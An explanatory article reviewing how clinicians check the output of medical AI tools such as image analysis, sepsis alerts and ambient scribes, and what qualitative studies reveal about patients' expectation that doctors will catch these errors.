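# Patients' Expectation That Clinicians Will Catch Errors Made by Healthcare AI

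## How AI enters medical care and where the clinician stands

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse medical images, estimate which patients are likely to get worse, suggest treatments, and draft messages and notes. In most of these uses, the software's output goes to a clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional who treats the patient, and the clinician decides what to do with it. In surveys and interviews, patients often say they accept this arrangement only if the clinician checks the output and keeps the software's mistakes from reaching them.

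An AI error is an output that is wrong for the patient, such as a missed tumour, a false alarm, an invented fact or an omission. To catch one, a clinician has to notice and correct it before it does harm. This can be easy or nearly impossible. Much depends on what the clinician can look at besides the output, which varies widely between tools.

### Images, risk scores and treatment suggestions

Image-analysis software marks areas that look abnormal on an X-ray, CT scan or similar image, or estimates the probability that a disease is present. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of how US hospitals govern AI, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) report that such software is comparable in accuracy to expert radiologists. They also report that some radiology systems performed substantially worse in hospitals whose patients differed from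 those in the training data.

If the software leaves a small lung tumour unmarked, the radiologist can still find it, because the whole scan is on the screen, usually with earlier scans and the reason for the referral. Some departments show the software's marks as soon as the radiologist opens the scan, while others show them only after a first unaided reading. The radiologist may still miss the tumour, since people tend to follow a machine's output even against other evidence (automation bias), but clinicians are rarely in a better position to check. The family doctor who ordered the scan is in a worse position. She knows the patient's symptoms and history, but she receives a written report and may not be able to read the image herself.

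Risk prediction software runs in the background, using data from the patient's record, such as heart rate and blood results, to calculate how likely an event is. A common target is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Conteh and colleagues, some models predict sepsis hours before staff would detect it. The nurse or doctor sees a score, or an alert once the score passes a threshold. They can examine the patient and look at the same measurements, but they can't yet check the prediction against the outcome. False alarms are a well-known problem. Conteh and colleagues describe sepsis tools that went into use without enough testing outside the place where they were built, and that produced so many alerts that clinicians responded less to patients who really were deteriorating.

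Treatment software proposes a drug, a dose or a next test, typically while the doctor is deciding what to order. In cancer care it may base the proposal on an analysis of the patient's genes. The doctor can check the proposal against the record, the published guidelines, her own training and what the patient tells her. For example, the software may propose the standard dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body, for a patient whose kidneys are failing, because the latest blood test was done at another hospital and never reached the software. The dose looks ordinary. A doctor who has heard about the blood test will stop it, but one who works from the same incomplete record as the software probably won't. She is even less able to catch an error in the genetic analysis, because she cannot redo it by eye.

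### Drafted messages and notes

Many patients now write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website attached to the medical record. Some health systems have added software that drafts the reply. The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and can open the record if there is time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that most live pilots ran in the message inbox of Epic, a widely used electronic record system, and that clinicians edited nearly all drafts before sending them.

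*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 100 clinicians working in Dutch, includes an exchange in which a patient recovering from norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft answer was to wait until three weeks after the symptoms, because the virus can stay in the stool that long. The clinician saw in the patient's record that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, and told the patient to wait until four weeks after the virus. Nothing in the draft itself looks wrong, but the clinician judged it wrong for the test this patient was about to have.

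How much such drafts matter depends on whether clinicians use them. Clinicians in the Dutch-language study started from the draft in 58% of their 919 replies, and fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software there produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. An error in a discarded draft harms nobody, though someone may still have had to read it.

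AI's other big drafting job is writing visit notes. An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and turns the transcript into a draft note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe how their Amsterdam cardiology department uses one. A smartphone on the desk records the visit and uploads the recording when it ends. A draft appears in the patient's record 15 to 60 seconds later, sometimes with suggested orders. The cardiologist reads, corrects and signs the draft, and from then on is fully responsible for its contents. She can check the draft against the patient's record and, just as usefully, against her own memory of the visit.

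Checking the draft still takes time. Meijer and de Jong found that waiting for the draft and reading it somewhat lengthened the gap between patients. They were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but came to regard this as unsafe with AI drafts, where every line needs reading. Clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, according to *For the record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare.

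*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. Of the rated drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained a hallucination (information the software made up), and 9.3% garbled or misattributed something that had been mentioned. Most of the errors were minor, but 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if it stayed in. These included a wrong dose in the plan, a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was never part of the plan.

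These counts are probably too low, because the physicians were volunteers rating their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and any errors they missed were not counted. In the pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data entirely unchanged. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the rated drafts, so even a careful reader would have left many notes alone. The variation between physicians gives more reason to suspect that some did not check carefully. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, and differences in specialty or writing style would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

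The next doctor to see the patient was not in the room and may read only the finished note. A doctor taking over a patient's care during a long hospital stay may get an AI summary of a record that runs to hundreds of pages. She can check the summary against the record, but a full check means doing the reading the summary was supposed to save her, so in practice she may have only the summary to go on.

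### Errors that show and errors that don't

Some errors are obvious to a cardiologist from the text alone. Meijer and de Jong's scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". It also put advice to continue chemotherapy into a cardiology note after a patient had talked about an earlier cancer.

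Other errors read exactly like correct entries. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong on simulated medication histories. One error recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, and another listed a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. The Davis physicians found an anxiety medicine listed for the patient that the patient's spouse took. Reading the text closely will not expose these errors. The reader needs a reason to check, and then has to remember the conversation, look at the medicine box or ask the patient again. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that AI errors may stand out less on the page than clinicians' own, which would make them harder to find in a routine read-through. This has been argued rather than measured, but the prawn allergy error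 is consistent with it.

Sometimes the clinician never had the information that would expose the error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. The numbers are small, but the scribes reproduced 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient, compared with only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language heard only the interpreter's faulty version, so a note that repeats it matches her memory of the visit. Although the interpreter made the mistake, the patient's note is still wrong, and only the patient or another interpreter could point it out.

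Other errors are omissions. A draft that leaves out the patient's weight loss, as one did at Davis, contains no false sentence to correct. *For the record* points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Drafted messages have the same weakness. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that, in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, the AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions a physician would have asked.

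A clinician can at least read a note that has an omission, but a sepsis alert that never fires leaves her with nothing to review. She will notice the patient's decline only if she is already watching for it. Conteh and colleagues cite a well-known case of this kind, which Obermeyer documented. A widely used algorithm that selected patients for advanced care programs systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A corrected version would have selected more than twice as many Black patients. A doctor treating a patient the algorithm passed over would have seen no flag and no wrong number to question. Finding the pattern took an analysis of many patients at once, which a clinician cannot do from the bedside.

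### How many clinicians use AI

Most clinicians in the United States use AI for at least some of their work. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 clinicians by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, in which 89% had used AI for work in the past year. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February and found that over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023.

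Both totals include many uses that have little to do with judging a particular patient. The most common uses among the primary care doctors in the West Health-Gallup survey were looking up medicines (78%) and looking up symptoms and conditions (76%). Still, 53% had used AI to review patients' test results or imaging, 50% to write clinical notes and 47% to summarise records or retrieve information from them. So about half of these doctors have already used AI output about someone in their care, which they may or may not have checked.

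Only 20% of the clinicians had received any formal training on AI. The other 80% may still have learned to spot its errors by using it, and formal training does not necessarily teach people to find mistakes. But Meijer and de Jong describe wariness of typical AI mistakes as a new skill that their experience of supervising junior doctors had not given them. If most clinicians are learning this skill, they are evidently learning it on the job.

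Patients see little of how AI is used in their care. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 46% of US adults in a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll did not know whether AI had ever played a part in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% told Pew it is extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when it is used. Patients who don't know that AI was used can't ask whether anyone checked its output.

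The expectation is that AI may help with a patient's care as long as a clinician checks its work and can overrule it. Of the US adults in West Health and Gallup's patient survey, 56% said they would be comfortable with this arrangement. Whether this is a modest request depends on what exactly patients are asking the clinician to do, whether a clinician can do it with the information and time available, and who has to answer for the harm when an error gets through anyway.

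## How qualitative studies find out what patients expect

When US adults told West Health and Gallup that they would be comfortable with clinician-checked AI, they were responding to an arrangement the pollsters had described. Pollsters can count people this way, but they can't learn what those people would have asked for in their own words, or why. Qualitative researchers study this by holding long conversations with a small number of patients and looking for patterns in what they say. The expectation that clinicians will catch AI errors comes through most clearly in these studies.

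*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is an early report of patients' expectation that clinicians will catch AI errors. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, talked with 87 of its patients between November 2019 and February 2020, before generative AI, the kind that writes notes and messages, had reached clinics.

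### From a phone call to a theme

The team phoned 946 people who had visited a Mayo primary care clinic in Minnesota or Wisconsin, and about 9% took part. Participants had to be over 18 and able to hold a conversation in English, and they received $50. People who agree to talk about AI are probably more interested in it, or more worried about it, than people who don't.

The researchers divided the 87 participants into 15 focus groups of three to seven people. A focus group is a guided discussion in which participants respond to each other as well as to the moderator. One researcher moderated each group while two others took notes and asked follow-up questions. Each session lasted 90 minutes and began with a discussion of what AI meant to the participants. The moderator then briefly explained what AI is and gave examples from outside medicine.

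No participant reported that AI had ever affected their own care, so the researchers gave them vignettes, or short descriptions of a case, to react to. Groups 1 to 6 discussed software that analyses medical images, a chatbot that answers questions about a procedure, and a tool that flags patients at risk of a preventable condition. Groups 7 to 15 instead discussed a tool for complex diagnoses, a chatbot in a routine check-up, and a system that monitors patients in intensive care. After each vignette, the moderator asked participants what their first reactions were and how they would feel if doctors used the tool on them or someone they loved. For some cases the moderator also had probes, or prepared questions, on particular points such as the use of data or the relationship with the clinician.

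A transcription service typed up the recordings word for word. The analysts then coded the transcripts, attaching labels, called codes, to passages so that they could later read everything on the same subject together. A remark that a doctor should check the AI's diagnosis might be labeled "clinician oversight". The Mayo team drew up its list of codes from notes written after each session. Three analysts tried the list on three transcripts, revised it and applied it to all 15. Two of them coded each transcript separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

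A theme is a broader claim that researchers build from related codes, and this step takes the most judgement. They have to decide that remarks about second opinions, final decisions and a human in the intensive care unit belong together, and then name the theme. Richardson and colleagues chose "Patients expect their clinicians to ensure AI safety". Having two coders guards against one analyst's carelessness or preconceptions, but it doesn't show that another team would have arrived at the same theme, because both coders worked from a list their own team had written.

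The researchers stopped holding groups once they agreed that they had reached saturation, the point at which new discussions no longer bring up new themes. Saturation depends on who takes part and what they discuss. A sixteenth group of Mayo patients discussing the same three vignettes would probably have added little, but a group of recent immigrants, or a group discussing an AI scribe, might have raised new themes.

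### Final say or second opinion

Participants felt that their clinicians should protect them from the harm an AI error could do, though they differed on what this role involved. A common view was that the doctor should make the final decision about treatment and stay responsible for the patient. One participant said that the doctor "always has the responsibility to be checking for you", while the AI is "just a tool". The participant was using "responsibility" to mean a duty to check, rather than blame after an error.

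Other participants were willing to give the software more authority, as long as the clinician provided "checks and balances" or a "second opinion". One was happy for AI to tell a doctor what to do, but wanted "a human there making sure that it's doing what it's supposed to". Most participants felt strongly that AI in a clinic should not choose treatment or monitor patients on its own.

These versions require different amounts of work from the doctor. A doctor who makes the final decision arguably has to form her own view of every case. If she only gives a second opinion, she can let the software go first and step in when something looks wrong, but this does little to catch a wrong dose that looks ordinary. A patient with either view could have told West Health and Gallup that they were comfortable with clinician-checked AI.

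Participants also wanted the doctor to adapt the AI's advice to each patient. A patient might refuse the recommended treatment or have a problem that is new to the AI. A recommendation that is right for most people could therefore be an error for a particular patient, and the doctor would have to know that patient well enough to notice the error.

All three quotations under this theme come from focus group 13, so readers can't tell how many of the other 14 groups raised it. Other groups may have held the same view, since researchers tend to quote whoever put a point best. Group 13 also discussed the intensive care monitor, as did some other groups, which may be why one of its members was thinking about "a machine doing the treatment" and wanted a person there.

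Participants also worried that doctors would come to depend on AI. One asked what would happen if the system went down after doctors had grown used to AI reading everything and lost the skill to do it themselves. Doctors who can't read a scan without the software can't catch its mistakes either, so at least some of these patients doubted that doctors would remain able to provide the check they were asking for.

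### How far one study reaches

Of the 87 participants, 93% were white and 87% had education beyond high school. Richardson and colleagues add that the participants had better insurance than is typical, and advise caution about applying the results to other patients.

Of the participants, 45% had worked in healthcare or health science, for 17 years on average, and it's hard to say how this affected the results. Someone who has worked on a ward may trust doctors to check because she has seen them do it carefully, or insist on checking because she has seen how easily errors go unnoticed. She also knows what a clinician's check involves, while other patients may be picturing something much more thorough. The article doesn't report the healthcare workers' views separately, so readers can't compare the two groups.

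The lack of experience also matters because participants were imagining how they would feel about tools that a researcher had just described to them. Richardson and colleagues accept that some may have misunderstood the technology. A patient whose tumour the software missed may want quite different things of her doctor than these participants did. None of the six vignettes involved software that drafts notes or replies to messages, which many clinicians now use. The theme probably extends to those tools, because participants spoke about the doctor's duty in general terms, but people may care less about who checks a note than about who reads a scan.

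The study also can't show what percentage of patients hold a given view. For this theme, it reports little more precise than "most participants", and counting remarks in the transcripts would not help much. In a group of six, two people may argue that doctors should have the final say while the other four keep quiet, either because they agree or because they disagree and don't want an argument. People also pick up ideas from each other, so the 87 participants' answers were not independent. Richardson and colleagues recommend surveys to find out how common each concern is.

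The studies did establish that some patients raised this demand themselves, without a list of answers to choose from, and gave reasons for it. That is useful to know before writing a survey, because a survey can only include answers its writers have thought of.

### What a review adds

One way to deal with small samples is to combine many studies. In *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched five databases, screened 11,958 records and kept 25 qualitative studies covering 528 patients. Because the findings weren't numbers that could be averaged, two researchers read the studies repeatedly, grouped similar findings and merged the groups into six themes. Hou and colleagues rated their confidence in one of these themes, trust and accountability, as "high".

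That rating comes from GRADE-CERQual, a method for judging the findings of qualitative reviews. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* defines confidence as the extent to which a finding "is a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". Reviewers consider four things:

- methodological limitations, or weaknesses in how researchers carried out the original studies
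- coherence, or how well the finding fits what those studies reported
- adequacy, or whether there is enough data and whether it is detailed enough
- relevance, or how closely the settings of the studies match the review's question

A finding starts at the high level, and reviewers lower it if they have concerns about any of the four. *Women’s views and experiences of augmentation of labour with synthetic oxytocin infusion*, the plan for a childbirth review that uses the same method, defines the levels. High means the finding is "highly likely" to be a reasonable representation, moderate means "likely" and low means "possible".

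The trust and accountability theme drew on 13 of the 25 studies, and Hou and colleagues had only minor concerns, all about methods. Their ethics and equity theme drew on eight studies. They lowered its rating to moderate and had moderate concerns about relevance and minor ones about the amount of data.

High confidence doesn't mean that a high proportion of patients hold a view, or hold it strongly. It also applies to the theme as a whole, which is broader than the demand for checking. Hou and colleagues include two findings in the theme. Patients worry that nobody is clearly responsible for AI errors, and they accept AI more readily when their medical team recommends it. These findings don't establish whether patients think their own doctor must catch the errors.

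Both patient quotations in the review's section on responsibility come from one focus group in the Mayo study, group 13, which had at most seven members. Hou and colleagues use one of them, the remark about the doctor's responsibility to be checking, to illustrate patients' uncertainty about who is responsible for AI errors, but the speaker was talking about checking and was not uncertain. The other is from a participant who wanted to be able to correct the AI when it was wrong. It fits better, because the review also reports that patients want to challenge AI's judgements.

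Citing the review and the Mayo study as separate support for the clinician's role as safeguard therefore counts some of the same people twice. The Mayo patients make up about a sixth of the 528, more than twice as many as any other study contributed. Two of the German studies each had 18 patients, drawn from surgery, nephrology and home ventilation, and these may also be the same people.

The review includes independent studies with similar findings. In German focus groups with 35 patients from primary care and psychiatry, participants considered physicians primarily responsible for decisions involving AI. Responsibility for AI errors was also a theme in interviews with 20 radiology patients in the Netherlands. These studies are better evidence than the "high" rating that the Mayo result was not peculiar to Mayo. Some of the other 25 studies have little relevance because they concern chatbots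 that patients use without a clinician, including ChatGPT as a health coach.

Hou and colleagues also scored each study on a ten-question quality checklist. The Mayo study and eight others got 7, the lowest score among the included studies but above the exclusion cut-off of 5. One question was whether the researchers had addressed their own influence on the research, and Hou and colleagues judged that only four of the 25 studies clearly had.

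### How questions shape answers

Researchers influence the answers most directly through the questions they ask. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 16 patients of a hospital in Liège, Belgium, in late 2025, some in groups and some alone. Their interview guide included a question about who should be responsible for an error after the use of AI, followed by one about whether responsibility should lie "with the doctor, the AI developer, or both".

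The first question is open-ended, but the second offers only two answers. It leaves out the hospital, which typically buys the software and decides how much time the radiologist has to check it. A patient who has never thought about the matter may just pick one of the two. The Belgian patients consistently named the physician, and Koshmanova and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect how they asked. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, where the hospital was among the answers, patients put it ahead of both the radiologist and the developer. The two studies differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but the Belgian answers are poor evidence that patients would not hold the hospital responsible.

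The interviewers also began by describing a tool that would work alongside physicians and help patients avoid unnecessary biopsies, so patients had a doctor and a benefit in mind before anyone asked for their opinion. A later question in the guide was whether they were concerned about losing the human connection with their doctor, and why. Many people who would never have raised this concern will say yes when asked. Koshmanova and colleagues had a good reason to include the question, because hesitant patients in their earlier questionnaire rated this concern as high more often than any other. The interviews can therefore help explain the worry, but they can't show that patients would have raised it without prompting.

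The questions Richardson and colleagues report are more open, and none is about who should check the AI. This makes it more believable that the Mayo participants brought up the clinician's role themselves, although the probes about relationships with clinicians may have prompted them. But the article doesn't reproduce the vignettes. If the image analysis vignette already had a radiologist reviewing the software's findings, participants who wanted a doctor to check were partly agreeing with what they had just heard.

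Researchers' attitudes can also affect how they interpret the answers. Koshmanova and colleagues report that they challenged each other's interpretations because they were younger than most participants and more comfortable with AI. They did not try to get coders to agree, since they considered different readings useful, whereas the Mayo coders worked towards consensus. Ideally, a study would show readers that a theme is not just one person's reading, as consensus does, and also give them a better idea of whose reading it is, as the Belgian approach does.

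### Interviews, focus groups and citizens' juries

In an interview, the researcher talks with one patient at a time, for 30 to 60 minutes in the Belgian study. The interviewer can follow up an odd remark, and the patient can say things about her own doctor that she might not say in front of strangers. Interviews are especially useful with patients who have direct experience to report. The 18 men in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, a Norwegian study, had been through a diagnosis that involved AI, so they could talk about their own care instead of a vignette. The drawback of interviews is that no other participants are there to disagree, so a patient may say that the doctor should check everything and never be asked how the doctor would find the time.

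Richardson and colleagues chose focus groups because they expected participants to know little about AI and thought people would develop their views by reacting to each other. But a confident speaker can sway the others, and someone who would gladly let the software decide may keep quiet once the rest of the group has agreed that doctors must be in charge. A 90-minute session is also too short for participants to learn much about how often clinicians miss AI errors, which might change what they expect of clinicians.

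Citizens' juries give participants more time to learn and deliberate. A jury is a small group, selected to resemble the population, that hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*. They ran it in Australia in 2023, and it was the first national jury on AI in healthcare. The jury considered under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recruitment agency selected 6,000 households at random, then chose about 30 of the volunteers so that the group matched the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. The 28 people who completed the process spent 15 days learning online and three days together in Sydney, where they wrote recommendations in their own words and voted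 on them.

At the start, 11% of the jurors considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. By the end 86% did, several had changed how strongly they supported it, and support had grown overall. Interviews and focus groups are rarely long enough to show how views change with learning. But what the jurors learned also meant that they were no longer typical members of the public. Their recommendations are a better guide to what people might want after at least 24 hours of work on the subject than to what a patient has in mind when her doctor mentions that software has read her scan.

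Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* that the jurors welcomed AI in clinical care as long as strong governance was in place. According to the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, they were concerned with evaluation, fairness, patients' rights and a role for the community in oversight. The Mayo patients talked instead about their own doctors. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions, since the Mayo participants were imagining care for themselves or someone they loved, while the jurors were advising a country.

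The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that an Irish jury of 24 members met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. The jury made two compatible demands, that there be strong legislation and regulation and that AI always work alongside humans. IrishHealthPro adds that the jury thought AI could support clinicians but not replace them.

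A jury depends heavily on its organisers, who choose what the jurors hear. The Australian organisers did not tell jurors who had selected the evidence or publish those people's conflicts of interest. Nearly a third of the jurors felt they hadn't had enough time, and three felt that not everyone had an equal chance to speak. Frost and colleagues openly acknowledge these problems. They judged that the jury met most of their quality criteria, but three of the four people who made that judgement had helped to run the jury.

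Some of the same researchers also held ordinary discussion groups in Australia, the same country as the jury. Frost, Aquino and colleagues found in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that participants did not support AI that takes decision-making authority away from healthcare professionals. The Mayo patients said something similar, which suggests that the jury emphasized governance more because of its question and weeks of preparation than because its members were Australian.

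## What patients ask the clinician to do

The Mayo patients and the Australian discussion groups wanted clinicians to keep the authority to decide. Many patients in later studies want the same, but a doctor can have authority over a decision without having checked the AI output behind it. "The doctor should check it" can mean at least five different things. A patient may want the clinician to:

- make the final decision, so that no AI output affects her care until a clinician has chosen to act on it
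- verify the output, by comparing it with evidence that doesn't come from the AI, such as the scan itself or what the patient says
- fit it to the individual, by asking whether something that is right for most patients is right for her
- watch over her care as it proceeds, and step in if she gets worse or the plan stops working
- be the identifiable person who explains what happened and answers for it

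Suppose software reports a blood clot in a woman's lung and recommends a blood thinner. A hospital doctor who approves the drug without opening the scan has made the final decision without verifying the finding. A radiologist who opens the scan and sees the clot has verified it, but she may not know that the woman had a bleeding ulcer last month. The family doctor can't read the scan, but he knows about the ulcer and could fit the treatment to the patient. A night nurse who had no part in the decision may be watching over the woman's care and notice the first signs of bleeding. Afterwards, the senior doctor in charge of the ward may explain what happened to the family and answer for it, even if she was on holiday at the time.

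Together, these five people do everything on the list, but each does only one thing. Patients usually talk as if one doctor would do it all.

### The final say

Patients' demand that a human make the final decision is the easiest to document. For *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 kidney transplant recipients, 21 of them together with a spouse or other support person. Their German transplant centre was trying out software that estimates the risk of losing the transplant within the next 360 days. Thirty recipients trusted their doctor more than the software on final treatment decisions, six had mixed views, and none trusted the software more. Most had received their transplant over ten years earlier, so they probably knew transplant doctors well, while 31 felt they knew too little about the software. Their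 answers may reflect familiarity as much as a judgement about who decides better.

People outside hospitals give similar answers. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,518 UK adults in November 2022 about the examination of tissue samples for cancer. Diagnosis by a pathologist with AI assistance was supported by 97%, while 60% did not support a cancer diagnosis by AI alone. But "AI assistance" covers both a pathologist who studies the slide before looking at the AI result and one who signs whatever appears on the screen. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that people want a pathologist involved, but much weaker evidence about what they want the pathologist to do.

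Patients know that a doctor can sign a decision without thinking about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (Gundlack, Negash and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 35 patients around Halle and Erlangen. These are almost certainly the German groups of that size in Hou and colleagues' review. A 29-year-old feared that doctors would come to rely on a program so heavily that its results would be "simply signed off without checking", and thought staff shortages made this a very big danger. *Exploring Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Flanagan, Spurway and colleagues, 2026) found the same worry among 29 adults interviewed in the English West Midlands, all with two or more long-term conditions. A 75-year-old woman hoped her doctor wouldn't just hand over a prescription without really looking at what the computer had produced. One of the kidney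 patients dreaded a situation "where the doctor no longer thinks".

In each of these imagined scenes, the doctor still has the final say, so a hospital rule requiring a doctor to approve every AI recommendation would not address what these patients fear.

Some patients want to share the decision with the doctor. A 38-year-old woman in the kidney study said the final decision should be "ours", meaning the patient's, the support person's and the physician's. Patients who do leave everything to the doctor may not have chosen this freely. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (Arbelaez Ossa, 2025) reports on interviews with 21 hospital outpatients in Basel and 21 professionals who work with medical AI. Most of the patients saw AI as unavoidable, and several thought they were too old or too poorly informed to judge it. One said, "I don't feel intelligent enough to judge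 it". Such patients may rely on the doctor to cope with having no influence, rather than because they have considered who should decide.

### An opinion of the doctor's own

The patients in Karger's *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* wanted the most demanding form of verification. She held seven focus groups with 34 patients in western Germany in 2022 and 2023, and asked them to imagine needing a scan for suspected multiple sclerosis. All but three would choose a radiology practice that used AI, provided that radiologists still interpreted the findings and made the diagnosis.

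Many of the patients wanted the doctor to assess the images independently, not only to check whether the AI result looked reasonable. One said that the doctor must evaluate the images each time and "form his own opinion". This request is sensible because a report that a scan is clear looks reasonable even when the software has missed a tumour, so the doctor has to look at the scan to find the mistake.

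Reading every scan independently also means that the doctor does nearly all the work she did before. A radiologist in the Liège study told Koshmanova and colleagues that AI saved no time, because "we just look at the scans the same way we do it". Karger's participants, however, valued faster AI-assisted reading only if it shortened waiting times, caught disease earlier or left doctors more time for patients. They can't fully have both an independent reading of every scan and the time that AI is supposed to save, and Karger didn't ask in any of the main questions which they would rather give up. The participants were also an unusual group, since Karger recruited partly through patient organisations and 30 of the 34 had the school qualification for university entrance. Patients who have thought less about diagnosis might accept less checking by the doctor.

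Other patients ask for verification in less specific terms. A 65-year-old man in Flanagan and colleagues' study wanted "some sort of second opinion thing built into it because AI is not foolproof". He didn't say who should give the second opinion, so a second program might have satisfied him.

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues) describes a two-hour session in the United States with 17 patients and family members on five uses of AI, including an AI scribe. One participant wanted the doctor to verify the scribe's note because "AI might miss something I said". Another wanted to review the note themselves before it went into the record. Patients may well be better than doctors at catching errors about what was said in the room, and some people who ask for verification would be willing to do part of it themselves.

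### Fit and follow-up

After verifying an AI finding, a clinician still has to decide what to do about it. Software may correctly detect a small, slow-growing prostate cancer in an 80-year-old man with severe heart disease, and a radiologist who checks the scan will find the same cancer. An AI recommendation to operate on him could still be an error, and only someone who knew about his heart disease would notice. A urologist in Liège described having to explain to patients that they have cancer but doctors can safely monitor it instead of treating it.

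Of the 36 kidney patients, 28 feared that AI would make their treatment less personal. One of Karger's participants called AI "the tin idiot" that just evaluates data. Participants in that study thought doctors could consider a patient's whole life and spot things outside the narrow question an AI tool was trained to answer.

Patients with several illnesses can be more critical of what doctors do now. The 75-year-old woman who worried about thoughtless prescriptions also felt that doctors had sometimes prescribed drugs without considering what she was already taking. She had been checking this herself and thought AI could do it much faster. She also hoped it would fit treatment to her better than her doctors had.

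There is less evidence that patients want clinicians to watch over their care as it proceeds. Two people described software that would monitor them and a doctor who would respond. A 65-year-old woman in the West Midlands liked the idea of a computer noticing that she needed a blood test and her doctor then sending her for one, which she called "a comfort blanket". A 65-year-old kidney patient imagined the software raising a red flag, after which the doctor would look into it and talk to him.

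The Mayo participant who wanted a human in intensive care was asking for something harder, because a nurse there has to watch the patient even when no alarm sounds. Watching the patient also differs from verifying an output, which may have been right at the time. For example, a low sepsis score can be correct at eight in the morning even if the patient is seriously ill by noon.

Some patients don't want software to monitor them too closely. Several in Basel found the idea of a device sending them health warnings irritating or stressful. One wanted experts to review any finding first, judge how serious it was and pass on only what was necessary.

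### Someone to answer for it

The demand that someone be accountable is clearest among the 16 prostate patients in Liège. "Responsibility must not be left unclear," one said. "There has to be a physician behind it."

That patient was asking for someone to be responsible for the decision, as well as competent to make it. Foresman and colleagues happened to test a similar distinction. In one of their scenarios, a physician diagnosed diabetes from a routine blood test, and a computer-generated human then told the patient in an online appointment without the physician present. Participants' average comfort with this was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. The other four scenarios each averaged at least 3.68.

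A doctor had made the diagnosis in that scenario, but no doctor explained it to the patient or took her questions. With only 17 participants, 11 of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, the exact averages don't mean much, but the gap is large. Part of it may come from dislike of talking to an artificial face, which has little to do with accountability. The seriousness of the news also mattered. One participant was clear that AI should not tell someone about a brain tumour, while others were happy for it to answer routine questions after a visit.

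Patients disagree about how much responsibility physicians should bear. In Gundlack and colleagues' groups, some held whoever uses the AI responsible, while others wanted developers, physicians, patients and regulators to share responsibility. They expected developers to make sure the system works and is secure, and physicians to choose a suitable system, use it sensibly and explain its results.

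The 11 physicians in the Liège study accepted that they would remain responsible, but they complained about having to answer for tools they don't control. They don't design the software, and they often can't see how it reaches a result. One radiologist said that if doctors still had to supervise everything and keep the responsibility, the software was "not worth the money". The radiologist thought it would be better if the developers took responsibility, though Koshmanova and colleagues report that this seemed unlikely in practice. Another radiologist pointed out that the software always gives an answer and never indicates uncertainty, so any doubt has to come from the doctor.

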